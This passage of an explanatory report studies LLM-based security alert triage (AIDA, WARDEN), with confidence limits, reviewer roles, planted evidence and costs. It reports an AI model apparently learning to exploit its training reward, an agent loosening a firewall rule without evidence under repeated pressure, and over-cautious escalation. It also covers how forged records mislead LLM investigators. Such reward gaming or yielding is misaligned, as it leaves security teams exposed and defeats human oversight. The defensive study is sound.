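AIDA doesn't calculate probabilities. The judge's prompt allows it to dismiss an alert if the evidence explains the activity as harmless, or if the alert itself contains no sign of attack tools, scanning or anomalous behaviour. An empty search counts as a gap in the evidence and doesn't justify a dismissal by itself. The strategist and the challenger have similar instructions.

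For the finance alert, the two rules give the same result. The ticket offers a harmless explanation, and without it nothing explains the download from a new address. The results can differ when attacks are rare. If one alert in 10,000 comes from an attack, *p* is 0.01% before anyone has searched, and the formula would let the team close the alert unread. Evidence would have to be about 500 times more likely under an attack than under harmless activity to raise *p* above 4.8%. AIDA's rule still requires somebody to look at the alert, which is safer when a team doesn't trust its base rate.

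The rules also treat empty searches differently. In the finance case, each empty search multiplies the odds of an intruder by 2/3. Without the ticket and before any search for later logins, the probability of an intruder is about 20%. Multiplying the odds by 2/3 for each of four empty searches would lower this to 4.6%, just below the limit. But if all four used the same wrong time window, together they are no stronger evidence than one of them, and perhaps no evidence at all.

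AIDA's wording is less clear about alerts that meet neither the standard for closing nor the standard for escalating. Escalation also requires concrete evidence, but the judge has to decide in the third round with whatever evidence it has. Its prompt seems to let it choose the more likely verdict when there is little evidence, which would amount to a limit of 50%. A team that used the formula as a tiebreaker would escalate many more of these cases.

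#### The cost ratio behind a confidence limit

Many systems close an alert when the model is confident enough. Closing alerts whenever the probability of an attack is below *p* amounts to treating a missed attack as (1 − *p*) ÷ *p* times as bad as a false alarm.

In the simulated company that Canale built, the ordinary rule closed an alert if the model called it benign with a confidence of 0.7, and a stricter version required 0.9. WARDEN, which Zane built for a 2026 thesis, scores each alert from 0 to 100. It marks alerts below 30 as harmless and those above 70 as attacks, and sends the rest to a person.

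| Rule | Closes below an attack probability of | Implied cost of a missed attack |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated company, confidence 0.7 | 30% | 2.3 false alarms |
| Simulated company, confidence 0.9 | 10% | 9 false alarms |
| WARDEN, score below 30 | 30% | 2.3 false alarms |
| Formula with a 20-to-1 cost ratio | 4.8% | 20 false alarms |

Few security teams would accept a ratio of 2.3. But the figures hold only if the model's confidence is an accurate probability, which neither system establishes.

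Canale enforced the stricter rule in code. The model could close an alert only if its confidence was at least 0.9 and the detection system's own risk score was below 0.9. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the number of detected attacks that disappeared from the analysts' queue fell from 17 of 39 to 11, but there were 4.6 more false alarms a day. Over the day and a half scored, that is about seven false alarms for six recovered attacks, which is worthwhile unless a false alarm is about as bad as a missed attack. The other 11 attacks stayed lost because a confidence limit can't catch mistakes that the model makes confidently.

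In Canale's complete system, alerts with a high risk score and a few rare, severe signals went straight to analysts without a model call. The system detected 127 attacks in three simulated periods, and 102 of them reached analysts this way. The other 25 depended on the model, and Gemini 4 lost none of them. In three new periods, it lost four.

Canale also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on labelled alerts in which the stated confidence was always 0.9. The trained model then gave 0.9 on every answer, so the rule in code that limits confidence was useless.

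A second round of training used rewards that implied a rule for closing alerts. Closing a harmless alert earned 1 point and sending it to review earned 0, while closing an attack lost 1 point and sending it to review earned 0.5. Closing therefore had the higher expected reward when the probability of attack, *p*, was below 40% ((1 − *p*) − *p* > 0.5*p*). This penalizes a missed attack only 1.5 times as much as an unnecessary review. Before this training, the model wrongly closed 36% of attack alerts of types it had not seen. Afterwards, it closed between 43% and 86% of them across six runs. Canale suspects that the model learned to exploit the reward but couldn't test this directly. Making the penalty for closing an attack five times larger had mixed results.

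### Results on two scenarios

On the 1,247 alerts, AIDA dismissed 7 of the 225 attack alerts and escalated 12 of the 1,022 harmless ones, for an F1 score of 0.958. The best earlier design, Direct-Prompt, scored 0.744. AIDA escalated 86 of the 91 attack alerts that Direct-Prompt had dismissed, and 23 of the 26 that all five earlier designs had dismissed.

The seven misses followed a pattern. AIDA caught 217 of the 220 alerts from directory enumeration and WordPress scanning, but only one of the other five. It dismissed all three alerts about scans of network services and one of the two about an attacker gaining administrator rights. Five alerts are too few for a conclusion, but they include the only ones from an attacker who was already inside, as in the finance case. (Three of the seven misses were the attack alerts with a nearly identical harmless log line.)

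AIDA scores well compared with the other model designs, but the simple program that escalates only alerts from two web-server rules would do slightly better on this test.

Tsegai and colleagues then ran AIDA with the same prompts on a second scenario that included password cracking, a hidden control program on a web server, and data theft. Of its 337 alerts, 20 came from attacks. AIDA caught 19 of them and raised two false alarms, for an F1 of 0.927. With so few attack alerts, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 24%. They don't report how the five earlier designs do on this scenario, so the test can't show whether AIDA keeps its lead. Both scenarios also come from the same family of simulated networks.

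The one missed attack was part of an enumeration sweep. The strategist searched for the exact web address in the alert, but that address appeared only once in the sweep, so the search returned only the original alert. The strategist dismissed the alert, and the challenger and the judge accepted the dismissal. A search for other requests from the same source would probably have found the rest of the sweep.

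### Which part reduced the misses

In the main test, the judge overturned 31 of the strategist's 1,247 verdicts, all of them escalations of harmless alerts. It never turned a dismissal into an escalation. Without the challenger and the judge, the system would therefore have missed the same seven attacks, but it would have raised 43 false alarms instead of 12.

The judge also never ordered a second round, so the challenger's objections never led to a new search. It upheld every verdict where the challenger rated its own objection at 0.2 or lower and overturned every verdict where the rating was 0.8 or higher. No rating fell in between, so a simple cutoff on the rating would have produced the same decisions.

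Tsegai and colleagues tested the roles by removing them for a subset of 300 alerts. The error counts in the table are calculated from their published rates.

| Version | Attacks dismissed (of 54) | Harmless alerts escalated (of 246) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist alone | 4 | 5 | 0.917 |
| No judge: the challenger decides | 3 | 9 | 0.895 |
| No challenger: the judge decides | 2 | 4 | 0.946 |
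| Full system | 4 | 1 | 0.952 |

The strategist alone caught as many attacks as the full system (a recall of 0.926). Removing the challenger made no statistically significant difference. Removing the judge did, raising false alarms from one to nine. But that version let the challenger make the final decision, and its F1 was lower than that of the strategist alone. Some of the judge's value may therefore come from restraining the challenger, which a system without a challenger wouldn't need.

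If a missed attack counts as much as 20 false alarms, the full system's errors add up to 4 × 20 + 1 = 81, and the errors of the version without a challenger add up to 2 × 20 + 4 = 44. The version without a challenger does better by this measure, although a difference of two missed attacks could easily be chance.

#### Evidence gathering, the closing rule or a hint

The improvement must therefore lie in the strategist, its prompt or the tools around it. AIDA averaged 4.79 tool calls before dismissing an alert and 2.27 before escalating one, whereas the five earlier designs made about as many calls before a dismissal as before an escalation. In every attack investigation, at least one of AIDA's searches returned a record before it reached a verdict. Ten of its 225 attack investigations included an empty search, compared with 97 to 208 for the earlier designs. AIDA dismissed four of those ten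 attacks, so empty searches remained a warning sign.

These numbers fit the idea that a stricter closing rule makes the model search more thoroughly before it dismisses an alert, but there is another possible explanation. AIDA averaged 1.17 empty searches per alert over the whole test, so nearly all of them happened on harmless alerts. It may have had few on attack alerts because it recognised the attack in the alert itself, escalated early and stopped searching.

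The strategist's prompt makes this likely. It contains the stricter standard for dismissals and an instruction to try other search terms and time windows after an empty result. It also includes a hint that for scanning, the alert's own content is often the only signal, and that traces of attack tools are reason enough to escalate. Nearly all the attack alerts came from scanning. Tsegai and colleagues had adjusted the prompts on 170 other alerts from the same scenario, so the hint may suit this test better than a company's ordinary alerts.

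They never removed the closing rule, the search instruction or the hint about scanning separately. All three are in the strategist's prompt, so they remain when the challenger and the judge are taken out. The five earlier designs lacked these instructions and also received rawer search results. A more informative experiment would give Direct-Prompt the strategist's prompt, then remove one instruction at a time. It would also include a version in which the challenger can read the strategist's reasoning, since nobody has tested whether hiding it helps.

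### Other models in the same roles

Tsegai and colleagues also ran the full system on the same 300 alerts with five models whose weights anyone can download. The error counts are again calculated.

| Model | Attacks dismissed (of 54) | Harmless alerts escalated (of 246) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49 | 43 | 0.098 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13 | 30 | 0.656 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 21 | 5 | 0.717 |
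| Gemma 4 31B | 0 | 31 | 0.777 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 4 | 1 | 0.952 |

Qwen3.5 9B made the same number of errors as GPT-4.1, while models many times its size did much worse. The protocol doesn't make up for a model that is bad at the task. Llama 3.1 8B would have done better by escalating at random.

The better model depends on how much worse a missed attack is than a false escalation, and on how common attacks are. Gemma 4 missed no attacks. If a missed attack counts 20 times as much as a harmless alert wrongly escalated, Gemma's errors total 31 and Qwen's total 81. But Gemma wrongly escalated about one in eight harmless alerts, and in most security centres nearly every alert is harmless. With the same weighting and error rates, Qwen does better when attacks make up less than about 8% of alerts.

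These runs are also the only test of the extra rounds. GPT-OSS 120B used them more than most models did, and they corrected seven wrong verdicts without changing any right ones to wrong. For Llama 3.1 8B, they corrected 18 wrong verdicts but changed 33 right ones to wrong. The other three models almost always finished in the first round.

### Reviewers in other systems

AIDA is so new that there has been little time to repeat the test, but a few other systems also use a separate reviewer. The most careful experiment is on a different task. *The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes* (Moutesidis, 2026) studied an agent that looks for security holes in a deliberately vulnerable web shop. A second model checks each finding before it goes into the report, and code enforces its decision. Moutesidis fixed the design in advance and ran the agent ten times with this stage and ten times without it.

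With the reviewer, the typical run withdrew two findings, and a median of 47% of reported findings were real, compared with 35% without it. Runs with the reviewer found 25% of the known holes, compared with 20% without it, a difference that could be chance. As in AIDA, the reviewer mainly removed false findings. This effect came from the second model, since the rules in code removed no false findings on their own in a follow-up experiment. Another model graded the findings, and the planned human check had not yet taken place.

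WARDEN's challenger is the only reviewer here that worked on alerts from a real security centre. WARDEN called it in for 35 of 60 alerts, when the alert was severe or the score was ambiguous. Zane found that the challenger never changed a verdict, though it changed the score by 10 to 15 points in four cases. Zane still considers it useful because it pointed out gaps in the evidence that the investigator then filled. Analysts rated 54 of the 60 analyses as correct, but WARDEN had sent 32 of the alerts to a person. Nobody can calculate WARDEN's miss rate without a known set of attacks.

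One of those alerts resembles the finance case. An administrator had removed 13 accounts from the most powerful group on a customer's network within about two seconds. Most of the accounts belonged to former staff or suppliers, and the removals happened during working hours, so they looked like a clean-up. WARDEN nevertheless gave the alert a score of 45 and sent it to a person, because it couldn't find the record of which computer the administrator had logged in from. The challenger agreed, and named that record as the one important gap. WARDEN also advised the analyst to look for a change ticket. WARDEN's third verdict made it easy to pass the alert to a person, whereas AIDA has only two verdicts and would have had to search again or choose one.

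Zane also describes AgentSOC, in which a language model proposes explanations for an alert and a program checks each one against a map of the network and its permissions. In the published example, the program rejected a harmless misconfiguration as the explanation because the user had no service or scheduled task that could have caused it. The same check would help with H3 in the finance case, since a faulty scheduled script would have to appear in the computer's list of scheduled tasks. AgentSOC is a proof of concept on an artificial network of 50 nodes, and its map would have to be accurate to be useful.

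#### A fresh start or a different model

AIDA's roles start from separate contexts but run on the same model. To test the value of a separate context, Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. A review in a fresh session, which saw only the finished text, had an F1 of 28.6%, compared with 27.1% for one review in the session that had produced the text and 21.7% for a second review in that session. Only the fresh session's advantage over the second review was statistically reliable. An earlier version of the paper also claimed an advantage over a single review in the original session, but Song dropped that claim after excluding a run whose records could not be verified.

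*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) then tested models from other companies on the same texts. GPT-5.4 did about as well as a fresh session of Claude but found partly different errors. Together, one review by each caught 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two fresh reviews by Claude. However, two reviews by GPT-5.4 were not significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may come from using a stronger reviewer rather than two different ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, was no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

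The errors in these experiments were in a finished text, so the reviewer could see everything it needed. A challenger that reads an investigation sees only what the investigator found. In AIDA's second scenario, a challenger from another company would have read the same single record of the enumeration sweep, and could have helped only by objecting that one record was too little evidence.

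## What happens when the attacker has planted the evidence

If the intruder on the finance computer also opened the change ticket, each method described so far would compare the explanations using a record that the intruder wrote. The matrix would count the ticket against H2, every debater would read it, and a challenger would find it in the ledger next to the genuine records. Better reasoning alone doesn't solve this, because inferring maintenance from a matching ticket is sensible if the ticket is real.

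Planted evidence means false records that contain no instructions to the model. In prompt injection, by contrast, attackers hide commands in text that a model will read. Some defences look for such commands, but Zhang (2026) points out in *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* that these defences don't apply to data that is merely plausible and wrong.

### The forged ticket in numbers

The earlier calculation assumed that 10% of intrusions coincide with a matching ticket by chance. But an intruder who has stolen an administrator's account may be able to use it to open a matching ticket. The table changes only the 10% estimate.

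| Chance of a matching ticket if there is an intruder | Ticket's likelihood ratio, intruder against maintenance | Probability of an intruder | Verdict at the 4.8% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.125 | 2.2% | Dismiss |
| 23% | 0.28 | 4.8% | Tipping point |
| 60% | 0.75 | 12% | Escalate |
| 100% | 1.25 | 18% | Escalate |

If 60% of intruders would forge a ticket, the investigator should escalate an alert that it would otherwise have dismissed. Assuming that 10% of intrusions match a genuine ticket by chance, it should already escalate when about one intruder in seven would forge a ticket. If every intruder would forge one, a ticket is even slight evidence of an intrusion, because only 80% of approved jobs have one.

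The investigator found no new records between the first row and the third. Its verdict changed because it asked who could have written the ticket, a question that isn't part of a plain matrix. An analyst filling in the cell for the ticket and H2 will probably picture an intruder who knows nothing about the ticket system, and mark it "inconsistent". If they picture an intruder who can open tickets, the mark becomes "consistent" and H2 leads with no inconsistencies.

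### What Heuer says about deception

In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer advises analysts not to rule out deception until they have systematically searched for signs of it. Step 6 of his method is to consider the motive, opportunity, means, costs and benefits of a deception from the other side's point of view.

An intruder has a clear motive to forge the ticket, which makes the script look like planned work, but no obvious motive to plant the download from a new address, which makes it look suspicious. An investigator deciding whether to dismiss an alert can therefore concentrate on the records that support dismissal, which are usually few.

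Heuer (1981) argues in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* that it is far easier to reinforce what a target already believes than to change it, because people explain away whatever doesn't fit. He cites Barton Whaley's study of 68 cases of military surprise or deception between 1914 and 1968. Deception succeeded in 91% of the cases where someone attempted it, and in 79% of the cases the deceiver exploited the target's existing beliefs. Some warning was available in every case. The success rate may be too high, since failed deceptions probably attract less attention from historians. Heuer's explanation still fits alert triage well, because an investigator already expects alerts to be harmless and a forged ticket only has to confirm that belief.

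Heuer also notes that people tend to accept or reject a source outright, so they treat information that is 80% reliable as certain. This helps a deceiver. A model makes the same mistake if it confirms that the ticket exists in the official system and then stops doubting what the ticket says.

The other habit is continuing to believe something after the evidence for it has been discredited. In one experiment, people tried to tell real suicide notes from fictitious ones and received invented scores. They went on believing they were good or bad at the task even after the researchers admitted this. It's unclear whether language models do the same, but an investigator that discovers a forged ticket could restart its assessment in a fresh context, without the ticket or any conclusions drawn from it.

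### A version of ACH for detecting deception

Stech and Elsässer (2004), in *Midway Revisited*, worry that ordinary ACH can make analysts easier to deceive, because analysts judge how likely a hypothesis is given the evidence and forget to ask how often the same evidence would appear if the hypothesis were false.

One example is the discovery of krypton gas in a country suspected of building nuclear weapons. An analyst who associates the gas with nuclear work may take it as proof of a weapons programme. But engineers also use krypton to test pipelines for leaks, and a government might release it to frighten its neighbours.

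Their revised procedure, ACH-CD (the letters stand for counter-deception), adds deception plans to the hypotheses. For each item of evidence E and hypothesis H, the analyst estimates two probabilities, and software compares them:

evidence value = log [ *p*(E | H) ÷ *p*(E | not H) ]

A value near zero means that the item doesn't help decide between the explanations. Events with strongly positive or negative values are the ones a deceiver would have to hide or might want to fake, so they are the best things to check. These often include events that should have left a trace but didn't.

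The finance case shows a weakness in the formula. If 60% of intruders would have a matching ticket, the probability of a ticket under "not maintenance" is only 20%, because most of that group consists of faulty scripts, which rarely coincide with a ticket. A ticket is therefore four times as likely under maintenance as under "not maintenance", which looks like solid support for maintenance, but only 1.3 times as likely as under the intruder hypothesis alone. A security investigator should therefore compare each reassuring record directly with the intruder hypothesis.

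Stech and Elsässer also distinguish local deception, which affects one source, such as a broken sensor or a dishonest informant, from global deception, which is a coordinated effort across many sources. One missing log could be a fault. If several unrelated records are missing or wrong, and all of them make the same account look innocent, a coordinated effort becomes more likely.

#### The Battle of Midway

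Stech and Elsässer applied both versions to the Japanese navy's planning for Midway in June 1942. The planners expected to surprise the American fleet and draw out its aircraft carriers. But American codebreakers had worked out most of the plan, and the carriers were waiting near Midway while false radio traffic suggested that they were still in the South Pacific.

Ordinary ACH gave nine items of evidence for the planners' favourite hypothesis and nine against, and ten for an ambush and seven against. ACH-CD gave eight for the favourite and nine against, and nine for an ambush and seven against. The two results were nearly the same, and both suggested that the planners should have taken an ambush seriously. The Japanese had considered all these hypotheses, but one at a time and never against all the evidence.

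A Bayesian network started with a 9% probability of an ambush, which rose to 70% on the evidence available in May and 98% by 3 June. One clue was that nobody had sighted an American carrier in the South Pacific after 17 May, although radio traffic indicated that carriers were there. However, Stech and Elsässer picked the evidence and set the probabilities knowing who won, so the figures can't show that a Japanese analyst would have reached 98%.

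*Detecting Deception Within a Probabilistic Modelling Framework* (McNaught, 2011) also gives some support for counting absences, reporting that including negative evidence along with positive observations improves performance.

### Four additions to an investigation

#### A deception hypothesis

The investigator can split H2 into an intruder who left the tickets alone and an intruder who forged one. The two versions divide the original 2% prior between them, so the split doesn't make an intrusion more likely before the evidence comes in. With the 60% estimate, the forging intruder accounts for about 11 of the 12 percentage points. A reader can then see that the alert depends mostly on the possibility of a forged ticket, which a single "intruder" column would hide.

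#### Source control and independence

For each record, the investigator should ask whether the suspected account could have created, changed or removed it.

| Record | Could the suspected account have affected it? | A check outside its control |
|---|---|---|
| Change ticket | Yes, if administrators can open tickets | Phone the person named, using the staff directory |
| Script run | Possibly, on the finance computer itself | Compare the copy in the central log store |
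| Download from a new address | Probably not, if network equipment recorded it | Search the same equipment for other computers that contacted the address |
| No later logins | Yes, by switching to another account | Search by computer and address instead of by account |

Records from different systems aren't independent if one account can write to all of them. The ticket and its automatic calendar entry are a simple case, but an administrator's account may also control a shared mailbox or a maintenance list. Agreement among those records provides little protection against planted evidence.

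The investigator shouldn't infer reliability from agreement either. Zhang tested software that compared the answers of four attack detectors to estimate how reliable each one was. When two detectors always gave the same false answers, the software rated them almost perfectly reliable. The two candidate answers passed on for checking then included the true one in only 60% of cases, compared with 99.5% when every detector had equal weight.

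#### Evidence that should exist

Heuer's advice to look for missing evidence applies to the ticket too. A genuine ticket usually has some history, such as an approval from a second person or a record of the same job on other computers.

Suppose 90% of genuine tickets at the company have a second approval, but 20% of matching tickets do when there is an intruder. A missing approval raises the probability of an intruder from 12% to 51%, and finding the approval lowers it to 2.8%. Either result settles the verdict under the 4.8% limit, so this search is more useful than several more searches for logins.

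#### A removal test

The investigator can recalculate the verdict with each record left out. The table uses the original estimates, in which nobody has considered forgery.

| Record removed | Probability of an intruder | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2% | Dismiss |
| Script run | 2.2% | Dismiss |
| Ticket | 14% | Escalate |
| New address | 0.2% | Dismiss |
| Empty login search | 3.2% | Dismiss |

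Only the ticket changes the verdict, so the investigator should verify it or escalate. The test resembles Heuer's step 6, but code can run it on every alert, and nobody has to estimate how often intruders forge tickets.

Removing records one at a time fails when the intruder has planted two that support each other. If the investigator removes the ticket but keeps the calendar entry, the entry supports the maintenance explanation just as strongly, so the verdict seems safe. The code should therefore remove together all the records that one account could have written.

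### What false evidence did to language models

Zhang comes closest to testing planted evidence in a security investigation. Four detectors examined recorded network traffic and classified each connection as harmless or as one of five kinds of attack. A language model read their reports, including their stated confidence, and gave a verdict or passed the case to a human analyst. In some runs, one, two or three detectors gave the same false answer, which for attacks was "harmless".

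The table compares the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, with that of two fixed procedures. Passing a case to an analyst counts as an error. The ranges cover both false detectors that stayed the same over a block of traffic and ones that changed from connection to connection.

| Investigator | No false detectors | One | Two | Three | False answer accepted, with three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
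| Model alone | 100% | 64–72% | 29–34% | 7–8% | 49–52% |
| Model reasoning step by step | 100% | 69% | 32–39% | 10–13% | 56–61% |
| Model with an independent check | 100% | 100% | 91–92% | 87–88% | Under 1% |
| Fixed rule with the same check | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80–83% | 0% |
| Weighted vote with the check as a fifth voter | 100% | 100% | 86–87% | 53–54% | 41–42% |

With one false detector, the model alone rarely accepted the false answer. Most of its errors were cases it passed to an analyst (25–34% of connections), which takes the analyst's time but doesn't let an attack through. With three false detectors, it accepted the false answer about half the time, and slightly more often when it reasoned step by step. When models accepted a false answer, they mentioned how many detectors agreed in 95% of their explanations, and an attacker who controls several detectors can arrange that agreement.

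The independent check compared the raw traffic with known examples of each kind, using data that the false detectors couldn't change. It worked better as a test of the leading explanations than as another vote, because three false detectors could outvote it.

The check needs to be accurate, though. When Zhang mislabelled 5–30% of the check's reference examples, the check's accuracy fell to between 90% and 59%. With at most one false detector, Qwen adopted nearly all of the check's mistakes, even when all four detectors were correct. The fixed rule instead passed 87–92% of those cases to an analyst. Treating the check as an extra voter worked better, with an accuracy of at least 98%. In the finance case, a phone call to the person named on the ticket is a good check only if that person remembers the job and the number is right.

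The experiment used models of at most 14 billion parameters and laboratory traffic from 2017, so larger current models may weigh the reports better. It also assumed that the attacker could not alter the raw traffic. An attacker who can disguise the traffic itself would mislead both the check and three of the detectors.

#### Debate with a false document

Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, had three instances of one model debate questions on general knowledge, common sense or moral judgment. Some of the instances received a short false passage that pointed to a wrong answer. The researchers compared each debate with a plain vote among three instances that answered separately, the same number of which had read the passage.

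Debate was never significantly better than the vote when one instance was misled. On the moral questions it was worse for all three models, by 7 to 12 percentage points, because the misled instance sometimes persuaded others that would have outvoted it. When two or three instances were misled, two of the models did better in debate than in the vote, by up to 24 points.

That recovery is unlikely to carry over to a forged ticket. Even when all three instances have read the false passage, a model can recall the right answer to a general-knowledge question from its training and bring it up, but its training doesn't cover whether somebody at this company planned work on the finance computer last night. If all the investigators have read the same ticket, discussing it gives them no new reason to doubt it.

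Becker and colleagues also tried adding a one-sentence warning that the passage might be unreliable. The warning recovered up to 18 points when the instances voted, with no significant loss when the passage was true. Such a warning helps a model that knows enough to contradict the passage. With the ticket, it would help only if it led the model to search.

#### False flags and false complaints

A false flag is evidence that an attacker leaves to make someone else look responsible. Meng and colleagues tested 15 models on detecting false flags as part of their threat-intelligence evaluation. GPT-5 did best, with an F1 of 0.679, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.501 and Gemini 2.5 scored 0.486. The seven models specialised in security scored between 0.286 and 0.582. These are 2025 models, and the task concerns who was responsible for an attack, whereas triage means deciding whether there was an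 attack at all.

False information can also arrive as a complaint. In one case from *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), an agent had correctly turned on a firewall rule after an attack reached a database of orders. It then received a complaint that the rule was blocking legitimate activity, but the log needed to verify this was unavailable. Qwen-3.8-Max treated the claim as unverified and left the rule on. Hy3 also asked for the log at first, but whenever it decided to stop, the software around it returned the task as unfinished. It eventually changed the rule to record attacks without blocking them, even though it had no new evidence.

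Both models detected that the log was missing, but only one kept to its standard of evidence. An investigator is more likely to keep to that standard if "not verified" is an acceptable final answer that sends the alert to a person.

### Would a challenger notice?

No published experiment has given a forged record to a challenger like AIDA's in an alert investigation. Tsegai and colleagues list "adversarially influenced" evidence among the risks of real use, but report no test of it.

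AIDA's design suggests mixed prospects for detecting planted evidence. The challenger checks whether the records in the ledger support the strategist's claims, and a forged ticket does support the claim that a ticket exists. Nobody can overwrite the ledger, which protects the history of the investigation but doesn't ensure that the records are true. The challenger may also object that information is missing, such as who opened the ticket. It needs no outside knowledge to do this, only an instruction to consider who controls each record. But the objection leads to a search only if the judge orders another round, which it never did in the main test.

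AIDA's closing rule could even help the forger. It allows the system to dismiss an alert when the evidence explains the activity as harmless, and a forged ticket meets that standard better than a search that finds nothing. Tsegai and colleagues suggest giving the system access to records of approved maintenance. This would prevent many false alarms, but an attacker with a stolen administrator account might be able to write those records. A safer rule would require at least one record supporting dismissal to come from a source the suspected account can't control.

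Other results suggest that a second reader often accepts a false premise. Becker and colleagues describe a 2026 test by Trivedi in which models reviewed a forensic examiner's interpretation of file access times. The interpretation rested on the unsupported claim that Windows 10 does not update those times by default. The models had enough relevant knowledge to reject the claim, but most confirmed the interpretation.

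A model can still reach the wrong answer when it has independent evidence. In an earlier version of Zhang's system, models accepted the false answer in 307 of the cases they reviewed. The independent check had pointed to the right answer in all 307, but in 88% of them the model's explanation cited the check as support for the wrong one. The fixed rule, applied to the same numbers, never accepted a false answer. Stating the check's result in plain words, such as "supports" followed by the type of attack, almost eliminated the problem, although Zhang wrote that version after seeing the failures. So when the staff member named on the ticket says they didn't request the work, code should act on that answer directly instead of leaving a model to interpret it.

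### The danger of suspecting everything

A model that looks for deception can find it in any alert. Heuer warned that the deception hypothesis is "almost immune to disconfirmation", because almost any evidence can fit it. A ticket that looks valid might be forged, and a missing ticket might mean the intruder was careless. Some CIA officers reasoned this way and became wrongly certain about the defector Nosenko, in the dispute that led Heuer to develop ACH.

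Suspicion also produces mistakes in practice. Whaley found ten cases in which an army obtained its enemy's detailed attack plans in advance. The armies believed all five sets of plans that were fake and rejected four of the five genuine sets as fakes. Ten cases are few, but these armies were evidently bad at telling genuine plans from fake ones. In November 1977, Israeli military intelligence wrongly judged that President Sadat's offer to visit Jerusalem was probably a cover for an Egyptian attack.

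Telling an analyst to be more alert to deception may not help unless they know which records to doubt. Heuer argues that a person who distrusts all the evidence falls back on what they already believed and discards whatever doesn't fit. If an investigator expects alerts to be harmless, the new address is the record that doesn't fit, so a general warning about deception could lead it to doubt the address and trust the ticket.

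Language models can also be too cautious when nobody is deceiving them. Zhang tested 300 connections on which honest detectors disagreed. Llama 3.1 8B passed 63% of them to an analyst, although a simple weighted vote was at least 99% accurate.

The plain matrix makes this danger worse. The hypothesis of an intruder who forges whatever is necessary is consistent with every row, so its column has no inconsistencies and leads or ties for the lead in every alert. A probability calculation limits this problem because the forging intruder has a small prior. Suppose the finance script had downloaded its file from a familiar address, as 95% of maintenance jobs and 40% of intruders do in this example. Even with the 60% estimate for the ticket, the probability of an intruder would be about 0.5%, and the investigator should dismiss the alert. Distrusting tickets changes the verdict only when other evidence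 also points to an intruder, which here means a new address. A matching ticket and a new address occur together in about 4% of maintenance alerts (80% × 5%).

The investigator should also say in advance what would count against forgery. If it names a second approval as the test and then finds one, it can't assume that the intruder forged that too. Forging it would require control of another person's account, which is a further and less probable assumption. Unless some record suggests that the second account is also compromised, the investigator should accept the approval and close the alert.

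## What these methods cost

Methods for weighing rival explanations use computing, which the team pays for by the token. They also delay the verdict while an intruder may still be active, and they take up analysts' attention. A method that adds little to one of these burdens can add a lot to another. For example, checking who approved the finance ticket takes one more search, but phoning the person named on it takes an analyst's time, and the answer may not come until morning.

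### How the tokens add up

A language model keeps no memory between calls, so the program has to send it the whole investigation again before each step. If the alert and instructions take *P* tokens, each search result takes *S*, and the investigator makes *k* searches before its verdict, it reads

(*k* + 1) × *P* + *S* × *k*(*k* + 1) ÷ 2

tokens. With *P* at 2,000 and *S* at 1,000, three searches mean reading 14,000 tokens and six mean 35,000. AIDA slows this growth by giving the strategist the newest result in full and only short summaries of the older ones.

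A matrix needs one judgment for each pair of hypothesis and evidence. A web note titled *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH)* describes a program by Scott Roberts that makes one call to list the hypotheses, one call per hypothesis to find evidence, and one call per cell. The program would make 16 calls for the finance case, with three hypotheses and four items, and 206 for five hypotheses and 40 items. If each cell call reads 1,000 tokens and writes 100, the 200 cells use 220,000 tokens. Rating a whole row per call would cut this to about 60,000. The same note describes a second program whose token use grows with the square of the total number of hypotheses and evidence items, so it is practical only for a few of each.

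In a debate, *N* instances answer a prompt of *P* tokens with *L* tokens each, then revise for *R* rounds. In every round, each instance rereads the prompt and all *N* answers:

tokens read = *N* × [*P* + *R* × (*P* + *N* × *L*)]

tokens written = *N* × (*R* + 1) × *L*

If three instances each answer a 5,000-token prompt and then debate for two rounds, writing 500 tokens each time, they read 54,000 tokens and write 4,500. The total is 58,500, compared with 5,500 for one answer. Six instances would use 135,000, more than twice as many as three, because the text they exchange grows with the square of their number. *HCP-MAD* (2026) found that using more than two debaters gave comparable results but took many more tokens.

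By the formula, debate also appears less wasteful in an investigation than on an exam. A vote among nine independent answers to the 5,000-token prompt would use 49,500 tokens, and the debate uses only 18% more. With a 200-token exam question, the debate uses 15,300 tokens and the vote 6,300. Most of the tokens in an investigation go to rereading the evidence, whichever method the team uses.

Shortening the evidence therefore saves more than almost any change to the method. *BlueSTAR* (2026), a design for automated cyber defence, estimates the cost of having a model read every raw event during an eight-minute attack. At 167 events a second, the model would read about 112 million tokens, which would cost $560 per attack with Claude Opus 4.7. A year of continuous monitoring would cost $37 million, compared with about $2,000 if the model read short pre-filtered signals once a minute. But a filter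 can remove the record that would have exposed a forged ticket, so the investigator still needs a way to fetch the original events.

### Tokens measured on alerts

Tsegai and colleagues recorded each design's token use and cost on their 1,247 alerts. Direct-Prompt, the single pass, used 5,075 tokens and cost $0.016 per alert at GPT-4.1's prices. AIDA used 33,942 tokens and cost $0.109.

Among the five simpler designs, using more tokens did not lead to better verdicts. Direct-Prompt used the fewest and had the highest F1. Self-Consistency used 28,002 and missed 31 more attack alerts than Direct-Prompt. Chain-of-Verification used the most, 33,438, and had the lowest F1. AIDA used about as many tokens as Chain-of-Verification and did far better, so how a design uses its tokens evidently matters more than how many it uses.

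In a test of AIDA's separate roles on 300 alerts, the strategist alone used 6,737 tokens per alert. Adding the judge raised this to 15,383, and adding the challenger as well raised it to 36,988. Together, the judge and challenger added about 14,000 more tokens per alert than the sum of what each added alone, which Tsegai and colleagues don't explain.

The only benefit of the extra tokens was a reduction in false alarms from five to one. At the study's average price per token, they cost about $29 over the 300 alerts, or roughly $7 for each false alarm avoided. That is cheap if a false alarm takes an analyst 75 minutes, the average investigation time in Prophet Security's survey. But the $7 figure is unreliable because it is based on only four avoided false alarms.

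### What the same tokens cost in November 2026

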